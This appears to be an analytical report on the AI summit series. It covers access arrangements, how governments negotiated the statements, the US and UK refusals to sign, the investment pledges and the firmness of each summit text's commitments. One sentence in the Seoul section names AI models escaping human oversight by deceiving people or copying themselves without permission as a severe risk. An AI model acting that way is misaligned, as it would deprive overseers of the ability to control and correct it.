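Monday's forum at the Grand Palais was for invited guests, who could move between talks, roundtables and demonstration stands, including a display of public-interest projects chosen by the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit. In a note to other EU governments in November 2024, the French foreign ministry described the day as a chance for hundreds of people from different sectors and regions "to mingle and interact". Journalists also had access, unlike at the Bletchley roundtables. In the evening Macron gave a dinner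 at the Élysée for heads of state and a few leading figures in AI.

The leaders' plenary took place at the Grand Palais on Tuesday morning. Heads of state and government sat with selected guests from companies, civil society and international organisations. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke shortly before US Vice President JD Vance. Vance left the hall before the next speaker, Ursula von der Leyen, began, and he also missed Macron's closing address, though he met both privately.

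The Business Day took place at the same time at Station F, a start-up campus on the other side of the city centre. Its director, Roxanne Varza, was also the summit's envoy for innovation and culture. Varza (2025) wrote in *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F* that guests needed a specific invitation, and that an invitation to another part of the summit did not admit them. The public investment bank Bpifrance and several associations of technology companies organised the day with Station F for companies and investors. Elsewhere in Paris, the programme included events on democracy and on the environment, and a half-day exercise for 250 to 300 AI and cybersecurity specialists to practise handling an attack.

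Only the cultural weekend was open to everyone, so a campaigner could spend a week at summit events without entering the Grand Palais. Start-up founders at Station F on Tuesday were in a different building from the leaders.

### How governments negotiated the statement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, needed the member states' permission to endorse a summit text. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), on 2 December 2024 the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate. Their officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and sent written comments. On 4 February the Commission gave them a final version, revised in response to those comments.

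On 5 February, Council of the European Union officials asked each government to vote yes or no by noon the next day, with no room for amendments, according to *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). After two extensions, voting closed at 19:09 on 6 February with every member state in favour, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). Italy added a reservation that it would decide later whether to join the statement's main project, a platform for public-interest AI, because it did not yet know enough about it.

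The 27 governments had thus approved the text four days before the official summit opened. They made up almost half of the 58 countries that eventually signed. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) still had "XX" in place of the number of participating countries, and it described the summit's discussions in the past tense although they had not yet happened.

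Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, published a 30 January draft of the summit statement that was almost identical to the final text. One sentence on international governance differed in the version that EU governments received on 7 February, but the published text went back to the January wording. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), released on 11 February, also named the nine countries founding the public-interest platform.

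On the Monday the summit began, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told Politico that the UK "was in negotiations" and fully engaged with the French, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. By then, a major concession to the UK or the US would probably have meant reopening the text with 27 governments that had just agreed to it.

Macron said countries could still sign in the hours after the summit, and some apparently did. Cambodia is missing from the Élysée's first list but is on the one published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Climate Action, which runs environmental conferences, later counted 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Whichever total is right, about 40 of the countries represented in Paris did not sign. Six of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the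 Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the UK and the US.

### Why the United States refused

The evidence for why the United States did not sign the declaration is mostly indirect. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency three weeks before the summit, when EU officials were already discussing the text. The draft referred repeatedly to inclusion, sustainability and the United Nations, and an article in Transformer before the summit expressed doubt that the new administration would accept it. CSIS reported that US officials disliked the focus on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

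The Times gave the most specific account. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the newspaper reported during the summit that the US had set conditions for the statement, which was not to mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published text leaves out existential risk but covers the other two subjects.

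Vance's speech explains the administration's general attitude better than its refusal to sign the Paris statement. He told the leaders he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He also said that too much regulation could kill the industry and that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, according to Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), published by the German broadcaster DW. His main targets were EU laws on online content and privacy. The Paris statement was not binding and regulated nothing, so a government could have signed it and still opposed those laws. A source close to the organisers told Reuters that the hosts had expected the refusal, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

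### Why the United Kingdom refused

The British government's official explanation for not signing was that it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. In a written answer in March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark said the UK had worked hard to agree a text but had failed on some parts of it. She also said it had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce. In July, another minister repeated the two objections in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025).

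Many observers suspected that the UK was following the US. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that the UK should consider declining if the US did. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the US and also pointed to an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that a spokesman for the prime minister's office denied any link, saying "This isn't about the US".

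The UK's official reasons for not signing are partly convincing. The statement does not mention national security, and the British did sign narrower texts while the Americans refused the main one. Vagueness is a weaker objection, because the Bletchley Declaration was deliberately general too. The government's claim that it did not know the American position is hard to believe, since the US objections were public by the Monday. None of this proves that the UK would have signed if the US had.

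The stated or reported reasons for the two refusals differed. The Americans objected to wording in the text, while the British mainly objected to the lack of stronger language on security and governance. Adding that language might have satisfied the British, but the wording the Americans disliked would have remained.

### Why China signed

France had worked for most of a year to bring China to the summit. According to Dennis and colleagues, Macron and President Xi Jinping confirmed in a joint declaration in May 2024 that China would come, and Bouverot's team met officials and academics in Beijing that November. Xi then sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as his special representative, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping’s Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025). Unlike at Bletchley, China's envoy was a guest at the leaders'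 level, and Macron met him the day before the plenary.

The text also suited Chinese policy, and signing it required little that China was not already doing. Dennis and colleagues note that China does not regard Western-led bodies such as the G7 and the OECD as legitimate forums for discussing global governance, but has supported UN resolutions on AI. The Paris statement mentioned the G7 and the OECD but based its plans for future governance on a UN agreement. It also included a promise of help for developing countries and a reference to the upcoming World AI Conference, which China hosts. According to PYMNTS, Zhang said in Paris that China was willing to work with other countries on AI security.

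### The investment announcements

Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, told guests at the end of the forum that French and foreign companies were committing €109 billion of private investment in France for data centres, computing capacity and partnerships with large French companies. He said that the government had identified 35 sites for data centres, and that France had power to spare because it had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. He closed by urging them to "choose Europe and France for AI".

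Macron said the total was on the same scale as recent American announcements, given the size of France's market. A few weeks earlier, Trump had presented a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years in infrastructure for OpenAI. That is four to five times the French figure, and the US has about five times France's population.

The €109 billion consisted of promises for the coming years. Macron gave no full list of investors and no timetable, and he called the investments "confirmed", which suggests that companies had already negotiated some of them. The summit cannot be credited with the whole amount, though it gave the companies a shared date and a large audience. CSIS judged that the event's size made consensus much harder but helped the French government attract interest and money. On the Tuesday, von der Leyen announced a €200 billion programme for Europe, three-quarters of it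 private money.

The large event also gave smaller groups a chance to form. The public-interest platform had nine founding countries. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union led a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Governments that disagreed about the main statement could still join these groups.

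### A separate summit for everyone else

The French organisers had promised unusual openness, and some of the sharpest criticism was that the summit was not open enough. In *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), published by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, Konstantinos Komaitis wrote that civil society organisations had found it extremely difficult to get tickets. He said that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day, met behind closed doors on the second, and wrote the final text alone. He compared hosting such a summit to hosting the Olympic Games, which brings prestige but rarely repays its cost.

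His complaint about the text is well supported. The EU's records show only governments and the Commission commenting on drafts, while the 800 people in the contact groups worked mainly on projects. They did have some influence. Nick Moës, who runs the non-profit The Future Society, told Transformer that a planned observatory on AI's energy use matched recommendations from his group's consultation before the summit. "Closed doors" is too strong for the plenary, since reporters covered the leaders' speeches, but it fits the dinner and the private meetings. On Monday, the French programme did put officials, executives and campaigners in the same building, though that didn't guarantee they would talk to each other.

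Laura Caroli of CSIS had a similar impression from the side events. She wrote that companies and investors were showing their products, while the other groups "seemed to be having an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Much of that separate summit was about risk. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides by the New Zealand academic Knott, describes a meeting where the journalist Maria Ressa blamed recommendation algorithms for damaging democracy and told the AI experts in the audience that they were responsible.

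Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who was in Paris, gives the safety community's version in the RUSI commentary. He writes that participants hurriedly organised their own presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He adds that the organisers gave a back room to the first full International AI Safety Report, which ministers had commissioned at Bletchley. CSIS confirms that the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul did not present them at the summit itself, although many had written them.

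Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the statement. These critics were judging Paris by the aims of Bletchley, which Macron's government had deliberately widened. Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction, according to Transformer. But the Élysée had also promised in its press kit that the summit would review the companies' voluntary safety commitments, and it is fair to hold the organisers to that promise.

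Dennis and colleagues had set three tests in advance: a secure future for the series, senior participation by both the US and China, and progress on earlier safety commitments. The US sent its vice president and China a vice premier, but only China signed the summit statement. The official programme made little progress on the earlier safety commitments. As for the future of the series, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits because this one had produced so little, although the Élysée had already announced on the closing day that India would host the next.

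## New Delhi: a leaders' meeting inside a public exhibition

Nearly everyone at the New Delhi summit went to the same place, whereas in Paris the leaders, investors and public had mostly used different buildings. The Indian government held a trade fair, several hundred panels and a meeting of heads of state in a single week at Bharat Mandapam, a 123-acre exhibition and convention complex in the middle of the city. It kept these audiences apart mainly by admitting them on different days. Anyone who registered could come on most days, but entry was by invitation only on Thursday 19 February, when the leaders and the heads of the big AI companies met.

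Twice in three days, the organisers had to empty the exhibition halls before the most important guests arrived, because everyone was in one complex.

### Who could go where

The Expo was the most open part of the summit. Its official website, India AI Impact Expo, welcomed companies, researchers, students, officials and anyone else interested in AI. According to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), registration was free, and an IT ministry official told reporters that anyone could register for any event on 16, 17, 18 and 20 February. At the gate, visitors showed a code from the summit's app or used DigiYatra, an app that Indian airports use to check passengers' faces.

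The same registration covered most of the conference. Registered visitors could attend panels, keynote speeches and open forums if they found a seat. Roundtables between governments, or between governments and companies, were for invited participants only. The sessions ran at Bharat Mandapam and at two other buildings in the city, Sushma Swaraj Bhawan and Ambedkar Bhawan, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

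Seven working groups produced most of the summit's smaller documents, and NDTV reported that over 100 countries took part in the groups. They covered economic growth and social good, access to AI resources, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, skills, science, and resilience and efficiency. The Expo's zones had the same seven themes. On the Tuesday the organisers released collections of case studies on AI in health, energy, education, agriculture, gender equality and disability. A research symposium followed on the Wednesday, and the council of the Global Partnership on AI met on the Friday.

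The leaders' programme began on Wednesday evening, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi was to welcome his guests at Bharat Mandapam at about 7 p.m. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026), from the prime minister's office, gives the next day's timetable. The opening ceremony started at 9:40 a.m., with speeches by Modi, President Emmanuel Macron of France, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and several company chiefs. At 11 a.m. the leaders toured the country pavilions in the Expo. Their plenary began at noon, and at 5:30 p.m. Modi joined a roundtable of chief executives on investment, research and supply chains. According to Upstox (2026), guests at the opening ceremony could enter from 6 a.m. and had to be through security by 7, more than two and a half hours before the ceremony began.

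| Part of the event | Who could enter | When |
|---|---|---|
| Expo | anyone who registered | 17, 18, 20 and 21 February |
| Panels and keynotes | anyone who registered | 16, 17, 18 and 20 February |
| Roundtables | invited participants | during the week |
| Working groups | participating countries and their partners | results released during the week |
| Opening ceremony, Leaders' Plenary, CEO roundtable | invited guests | 19 February |
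| Global Partnership on AI council | member countries | 20 February |

The Expo's website had advertised five days, from 16 to 20 February. The exhibition was then closed to the public on Monday, because Modi was to inaugurate it that evening, and on Thursday, because of the leaders' meeting. The organisers later added Saturday, so the public could attend on four of the six days.

### Counting exhibitors, pavilions and sessions

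The Expo covered more than 70,000 square metres, or about ten football pitches, in ten halls or "arenas". New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, lists 13 country pavilions, one of which was for Africa. The others were for Australia, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Serbia, Switzerland, Tajikistan and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China is on the list.

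Published counts of the exhibitors differ by a factor of almost three. The day before the opening, Business Today's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gave the number as more than 300, from 30 countries. *AI Moves from Labs to Life* (2026), published by NeGD, a division of the IT ministry, repeated that number during the event. According to The Tribune, the ministry put the number at over 850 on 2 March.

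The larger exhibitor count is the better one. New India Samachar reports more than 300 "exhibition pavilions and live demonstrations" and more than 600 start-ups in the Expo. With 600 start-ups, there must have been more than 300 exhibitors, so the 300 probably refers to stands and displays, many of which several firms shared. The two figures add up to about 900, which is close to the ministry's total if some start-ups had their own stands and were counted in both. The ministry published no breakdown, but it counted after the event, while the 300 dates from the planning stage.

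Business Today forecast more than 700 sessions, but New India Samachar afterwards counted over 500, with more than 3,250 speakers. *The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, by Fathom, an American non-profit that attended, mentions 400 official sessions. The figure of 500 is reasonable because it gives six or seven speakers per session, a normal size for a panel with a moderator.

### The first day: the halls emptied for the prime minister

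The trouble on Monday 16 February started with the access rules. According to an advisory the organisers issued the day before, the Expo halls would be closed to the public all day, and Modi would inaugurate them at 5 p.m. But the convention centre in the same complex would be open to registered visitors from 9:30 a.m. to 6 p.m. Drivers could drop people off at Gate 4 only until 2 p.m., and Gate 7 opened only after that.

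About 80,000 people came, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. An official told the magazine that the site handles about 100,000 visitors a day during its annual trade fair. The site was therefore used to crowds of this size, but people arrived all at once and found large parts of the complex shut.

Some visitors had nevertheless got into the exhibition halls, where exhibitors were setting up or showing their products. At around midday security staff cleared everyone out. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* that exhibitors had no warning and that the gates stayed closed to new and returning visitors until around 6 p.m. A PR specialist told Voice&Data (*India AI Impact Summit Day 1*) that the guards had promised a 15-minute wait. More than two and a half hours later, she was still outside without her keys or laptop,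 and the food outlets were closed. A videographer waited nearly four hours for his equipment.

Dhananjay Yadav, founder of NeoSapien, an Indian company that makes wearable AI devices, asked the guards whether to take his products with him. They told him that other people were leaving even their laptops, according to The Independent's *India's flagship AI summit descends into chaos amid long queues*. When the halls reopened, his devices were gone. Delhi police later recovered them with the help of security cameras. Yadav said several security teams had given conflicting instructions. Punit Jain, founder of the company Reskilll, posted a timeline of the day online and added, "Don't mobilise the ecosystem and then displace them," according to Business Today's *Day 1 of AI Impact Summit* (2026).

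Delegates told Reuters that some conference sessions had no room for everyone who wanted to attend, and some people due to speak on the Tuesday were still waiting for their details, according to The Express Tribune's *India's AI Summit opening in New Delhi marred by long queues, confusion* (2026). The passes journalists had been told to collect weren't ready. An exhibitor told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that some food vendors refused cards and electronic payments and sent customers to queue for cash. Amar Upadhyay, an analyst with a disability, wrote that staff told him there were no wheelchairs.

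Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, apologised the next day. "If anybody has faced any problems yesterday, we apologise for that," he told reporters, after calling the response to the summit phenomenal. He named no particular failure, but said a "war room" had been dealing with complaints since Monday and asked people to send in more. Conditions did improve, and the queues were a little shorter on Tuesday morning. *Scaling the summit* (2026), in Shaastra, the magazine of the engineering institute IIT Madras, compares the opening to the confusion of a big Indian wedding and reports "some semblance of order" on the second day.

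### The leaders' day: an empty Expo and closed roads

By Wednesday the government had too many visitors for the days it had left. *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that registrations had passed 300,000, more than the organisers had estimated. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at the IT ministry, announced that the Expo would close to the public on Thursday, reopen at 11 a.m. on Friday and stay open for an extra day on Saturday, with daily hours extended to 8 p.m. He said the Thursday closure was necessary because the leaders' meeting needed "a secured environment", according to *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19* (Panda, 2026). The same article's figure of nearly 250,000 visitors on the Tuesday alone is hard to believe, since that is how many people had registered for the whole week before it began.

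The ministry official who spoke before the opening had already left 19 February off his list of public days, but the Expo's website still gave the dates as 16 to 20 February without an exception. People who had planned a trip around that Thursday learned only on Wednesday that entry was by invitation only.

On Wednesday afternoon the organisers told more than 300 exhibitors to leave the halls again by 4:30 p.m. for security checks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. One founder had left her belongings in Hall 14, and a guard told her to return the following afternoon.

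Outside the complex, the leaders' movements stopped traffic. Delhi's police close whole roads when an important visitor travels through the city, a practice residents call "VIP movement". Nolan points out that the system may cope with one or two visitors, but dozens of heads of state and company chiefs had come at once. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, sat at a roadblock for 45 minutes and had to address an event about his report by video link, though he did reach the prime minister's dinner. Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, was invited to the dinner but gave up after four hours in traffic. Some delegates walked for miles because they could not find taxis or shuttle buses. According to Bloomberg's *Modi's Chaotic AI Summit Showed India's Clout and Constraints* (2026), even Mukesh Ambani, Asia's richest man, had trouble getting through security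 before his speech announcing the week's largest deal.

The restrictions emptied both the roads and the rooms. On the Thursday, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke in a hall that was more than half empty, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). Earlier in the week, visitors had crowded into the same complex, many of them hoping to hear these speakers. A student from the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that the government wanted to impress only the company chiefs, not the people who had crossed two states to see them.

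A security officer at the venue, Bharat Mandapam, said the G20 summit held there in 2023 had run more smoothly because it was small and by invitation. Some visitors instead suggested reserving one or two days for students alone. Either approach would have avoided some of the damage, but so would a separate building for the leaders, because the worst scenes came from moving one group out so that another could come in.

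Free entry also gave the organisers less control over what happened inside. Staff of Galgotias University presented a commercial robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree as the university's own work, and the government asked the university to leave. Protesters took off their shirts in the Expo hall, whereas demonstrators at Bletchley Park had stood outside the gate.

### What India got from the format

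The most obvious gain was the number of people the summit reached, especially young people. Vaishnaw said that more than 150,000 students had taken part and called it a world record, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026). Guinness World Records recognised a different record, for more than 250,000 pledges of responsible AI use collected in 24 hours. The organisers had aimed for 5,000. A pledge takes far less effort than a visit, so the number of pledges measures publicity more than attendance.

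Start-ups could show their products to officials, investors and the public in one place. *India AI Impact Summit & Expo provides common platform* (2026), from the state broadcaster Akashvani News, quotes Parvez Farooqi of IIT Jammu, who said the event had given his team great exposure to visitors and other exhibitors. Yadav, who temporarily lost his devices, had also come to support the government's effort. Only visitors entered free, and he had paid for his flights, accommodation and stand. Both the praise and the complaints are anecdotal, and the government has published no figures for contracts or investments that start-ups won at the Expo.

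India also drew more than 20 heads of state and government. The leaders of Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka attended, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), as did Guterres and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The broader counts of important guests are less reliable. Before the leaders' day, PMIndia forecast more than 500 "global AI leaders", including about 100 chief executives and founders, 150 academics and 400 chief technology officers, vice-presidents and philanthropists. Three days after the event, Akashvani News reported almost the same numbers as actual turnout. Attendance rarely matches a forecast so closely, so these are probably the planning figures.

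The investment pledges were the largest of any summit in the series. Vaishnaw said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India within two years, according to Fortune. Two Indian conglomerates accounted for most of the pledged money. Reliance Industries, Ambani's company, promised $110 billion over seven years for data centres and other infrastructure, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable energy.

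Those two promises alone add up to $210 billion, but they run longer than the two years the minister gave. Spread evenly, Reliance's money comes to nearly $16 billion a year and Adani's to about $10 billion. Together that is a little over $50 billion in two years, a quarter of the total he gave. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026) compares the $210 billion with the more than $630 billion that the big American technology companies expected to spend in 2026 alone.

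Some reports of the total are also wrong or inconsistent. Outlook Business printed the minister's figure as 250 billion rupees, which is under $3 billion and less than three per cent of what Reliance had promised. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) gives it as more than $250 billion for infrastructure, which is much more likely to be what he said. The ministry's later statement went back to "over $200 billion".

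The foreign pledges were smaller, and some had been announced earlier or also covered other countries. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, and it had committed $17.5 billion to India the year before. Two American venture capital firms, Lightspeed and General Catalyst, announced $10 billion and $5 billion. The investment company Blackstone led a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian company that rents out computing power for AI.

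The summit probably mattered more for agreements between Indian and foreign companies, whose chiefs were in the same city for a week, than for Reliance and Adani, which could have told their own government about their plans without it. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' data-centre business, and Anthropic announced a partnership with Infosys and opened an office in Bengaluru. On the Friday, on the sidelines of the summit, the Indian government joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that is trying to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals.

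New Delhi was also the first summit in the series held in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Iqbal Dhaliwal, who runs the poverty research centre J-PAL, told Jett and Perlo that the location had let the discussion centre on uses of AI that will affect billions of people there. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that no credible AI summit in the West would have chosen the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and that she liked the change. Other delegates were less impressed, including Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, who was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, power supply and the effect on artists.

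### Fewer decision-makers, and hardly anyone from China

People who attended told Jett and Perlo that the New Delhi summit was open to far more people than the earlier ones but had fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy. The attendance of government leaders supports this. Several dozen heads of state went to the Paris summit, and a little over 20 went to New Delhi. The United States sent its vice president to both Bletchley Park and Paris, but its most senior official in New Delhi was Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office.

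The complaint is less true of the companies. The chief executives of the leading Western AI developers came, though most visitors had no chance to meet them because they appeared on the day the public could not enter. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, cancelled a few days before his speech, and a colleague later said he was ill. Bill Gates withdrew a few hours before his.

China sent a vice premier to Paris, but Perrigo found the country "all but absent" in New Delhi, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". The simplest explanation is that the summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year, China's most important holiday, which fell on Tuesday 17 February, the second day of the event. In 2025, the holiday fell on 29 January, almost two weeks before the leaders met in Paris.

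The holiday may not be the whole explanation. Perrigo calls China India's "strategic adversary", while Jett and Perlo describe their relations as contentious but improving. If China had wanted to be prominent, it could still have sent a senior official for a day, as many other governments did. But it endorsed the declaration that weekend, so a boycott seems unlikely.

Ramadan, the Muslim month of fasting, began with the same new moon as the Lunar New Year, on 18 or 19 February depending on the country, so the leaders' day fell on the first or second day of the fast. Neither Perrigo nor Jett and Perlo mention Ramadan as a reason for anyone's absence, and it probably affected comfort more than attendance. Fasting delegates could not eat or drink through long security queues or a full afternoon of speeches. Organisers can easily miss clashes like these two when they choose dates mainly for the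 venue and the host's calendar.

Several observers thought the Expo had changed the character of the whole event. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Perrigo wrote that the summit, like the one in Paris, served as much to advertise the host as to conduct diplomacy. Fathom's staff were glad of the access but thought India had given up ambition on governance to achieve it.

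The size of the exhibition cannot have been the only cause, because Modi's guests had their own day and plenary, and the public was not in the building. But the Expo set the tone for the rest of the week and took much of the organisers' attention and most of the newspaper coverage.

### A declaration dated Thursday and published on Saturday

IndiaAI's official programme, *Agenda*, scheduled the adoption of a leaders' declaration for Friday 20 February, the day after the plenary. Vaishnaw gave his closing press conference that day without releasing the declaration. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) reports that he told reporters there was "huge consensus" but he wanted more signatories. More than 70 had joined, and he hoped to pass 80. He promised to publish the declaration the next day and declined to describe its contents.

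The declaration had still not appeared on Saturday afternoon, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The government released it late that evening with 88 signatories. The version on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has the dates 18 and 19 February in its title. Its opening describes the participants as gathered in New Delhi on the 19th, the day of the leaders' meeting and two days before the government released the text.

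The minister's explanation for the delay is credible, because the wording appears to have been settled already. On the Friday, the EU issued a press release quoting the declaration's sentence that AI's promise is best realised only when its benefits are shared by humanity. Perrigo reproduced the sentence the same day, and it appears in the opening of the published text with only a change of spelling. This does not prove that the rest was final, but a government does not usually quote a text in public while its main points are still open.

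The leaders are also unlikely to have settled the wording themselves. Their plenary began at noon on Thursday, and the chief executives' roundtable followed at 5:30 p.m. Even if the plenary had lasted until then, each of the 100 or so delegations would have had only a little over three minutes. As in Paris, officials must have done most of the drafting beforehand.

The French government had published its statement on the last day of its summit and let other countries sign afterwards. India waited a day so that it could publish a longer list of signatories. As a result, visiting journalists had to write their closing reports without the declaration and could not ask departing delegates about it.

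## What each summit's texts committed anyone to

The four summits produced nine main texts. Governments issued seven, and AI companies made the promises in the other two. None of the texts is legally binding on states, so their effect depends on how precise the promises were and whether anyone could tell if one was broken.

The table grades the firmest promise in each text on whether a reader can tell who must act, what they must do, by when, and how an outsider could check. "Partly" under "who" means the task falls to all the signatories together. Under "what", it means the aim is clear but many different actions would satisfy it, and under "check", it means the signatories report on themselves. The quotations come from the texts, except those for the New Delhi company commitments, which come from a consultancy's summary, The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*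 (2026).

| Text | Who | What | By when | Check | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | partly | partly | no | no | "we resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" |
| Bletchley testing statement | yes | yes | partly | no | "in time to assess the next generation of models" |
| Seoul Declaration | partly | partly | no | no | "We support existing and ongoing efforts" |
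| Seoul Statement of Intent | partly | partly | no | no | "our shared ambition to develop an international network" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | partly | yes | yes | no | "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, companies) | yes | yes | yes | partly | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" |
| Paris statement | yes | partly | no | no | "Founding members have launched a major Public Interest AI Platform" |
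| New Delhi declaration | partly | no | no | no | "as a voluntary and non-binding framework" |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (companies) | yes | yes | yes | partly | "by the next AI Summit" |

The grades measure how precise a promise is and don't account for how much the signer would give up by keeping it. The two company texts score the same, but a company gives up far more by cancelling a dangerous model than by publishing statistics about its users.

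### Bletchley Park: a shared warning and one dated task

The Bletchley Declaration is strongest in describing the dangers of AI. Its signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. No later summit text with such a warning has had the support of both the United States and China. China did not sign the Seoul texts, and the US refused to sign the Paris statement. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

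The practical part of the Bletchley Declaration is thinner and does not require any government to change what it does. The signatories agreed to an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies to deal with them, while accepting that countries' approaches might differ. They only "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities. The only date given is for another meeting in 2024.

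The testing statement from the leaders' group is a little more concrete. In it, according to the UK government, the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models, both before and after release. They said they "will plan to" develop best practice, exchange staff, collaborate on research, and work towards common testing methods, with shared standards to follow "in due course". The ten companies recognised the importance of working with governments on testing, but none of them promised in the statement to hand over a model. A UK government press release overstates what was agreed, calling it "a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing".

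Only the UK's AI Safety Institute had a deadline, which was to have its testing process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

### Seoul: an ambition from states and a deadline for companies

The two texts from the leaders' call in Seoul are full of words like "support", "intent" and "ambition". The Seoul Declaration paired safety with two other goals, innovation and inclusivity. Its annex, the Statement of Intent, lists steps that cooperation between safety institutes "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. According to the UK government's press release, the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network". In the copy published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders had only a "shared ambition" to develop one.

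The ministers were more specific the next day. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups trying to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They did not decide which ministry would write the proposals or who would receive them.

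Companies made the most detailed promises of the summit series. The text is archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies undertook to publish, by the time of the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. Each company is to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it chose them. It must also describe the safeguards that would keep the model below those thresholds and what it will do if they fail. If no safeguard is good enough, the company must not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

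The procedure has gaps. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold commercially sensitive details, and it can change its approach later if it publicly explains why. No outside body is responsible for verifying any of this, although the companies must explain what part outsiders play in judging their risks.

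### Paris and New Delhi: launches, notes and two new company pledges

Much of the Paris statement reports what had already been done. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the founding members "have launched" their public-interest AI platform, and the participants "have discussed" AI and energy. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and recognised a need for similar observatories on jobs. On global governance, they reaffirmed an existing commitment to start a dialogue and a scientific panel under a UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. They put no one in charge of the six priorities, which include accessible AI and avoiding market concentration. They intended to "follow up" at four later conferences but did not settle who would report there or on what.

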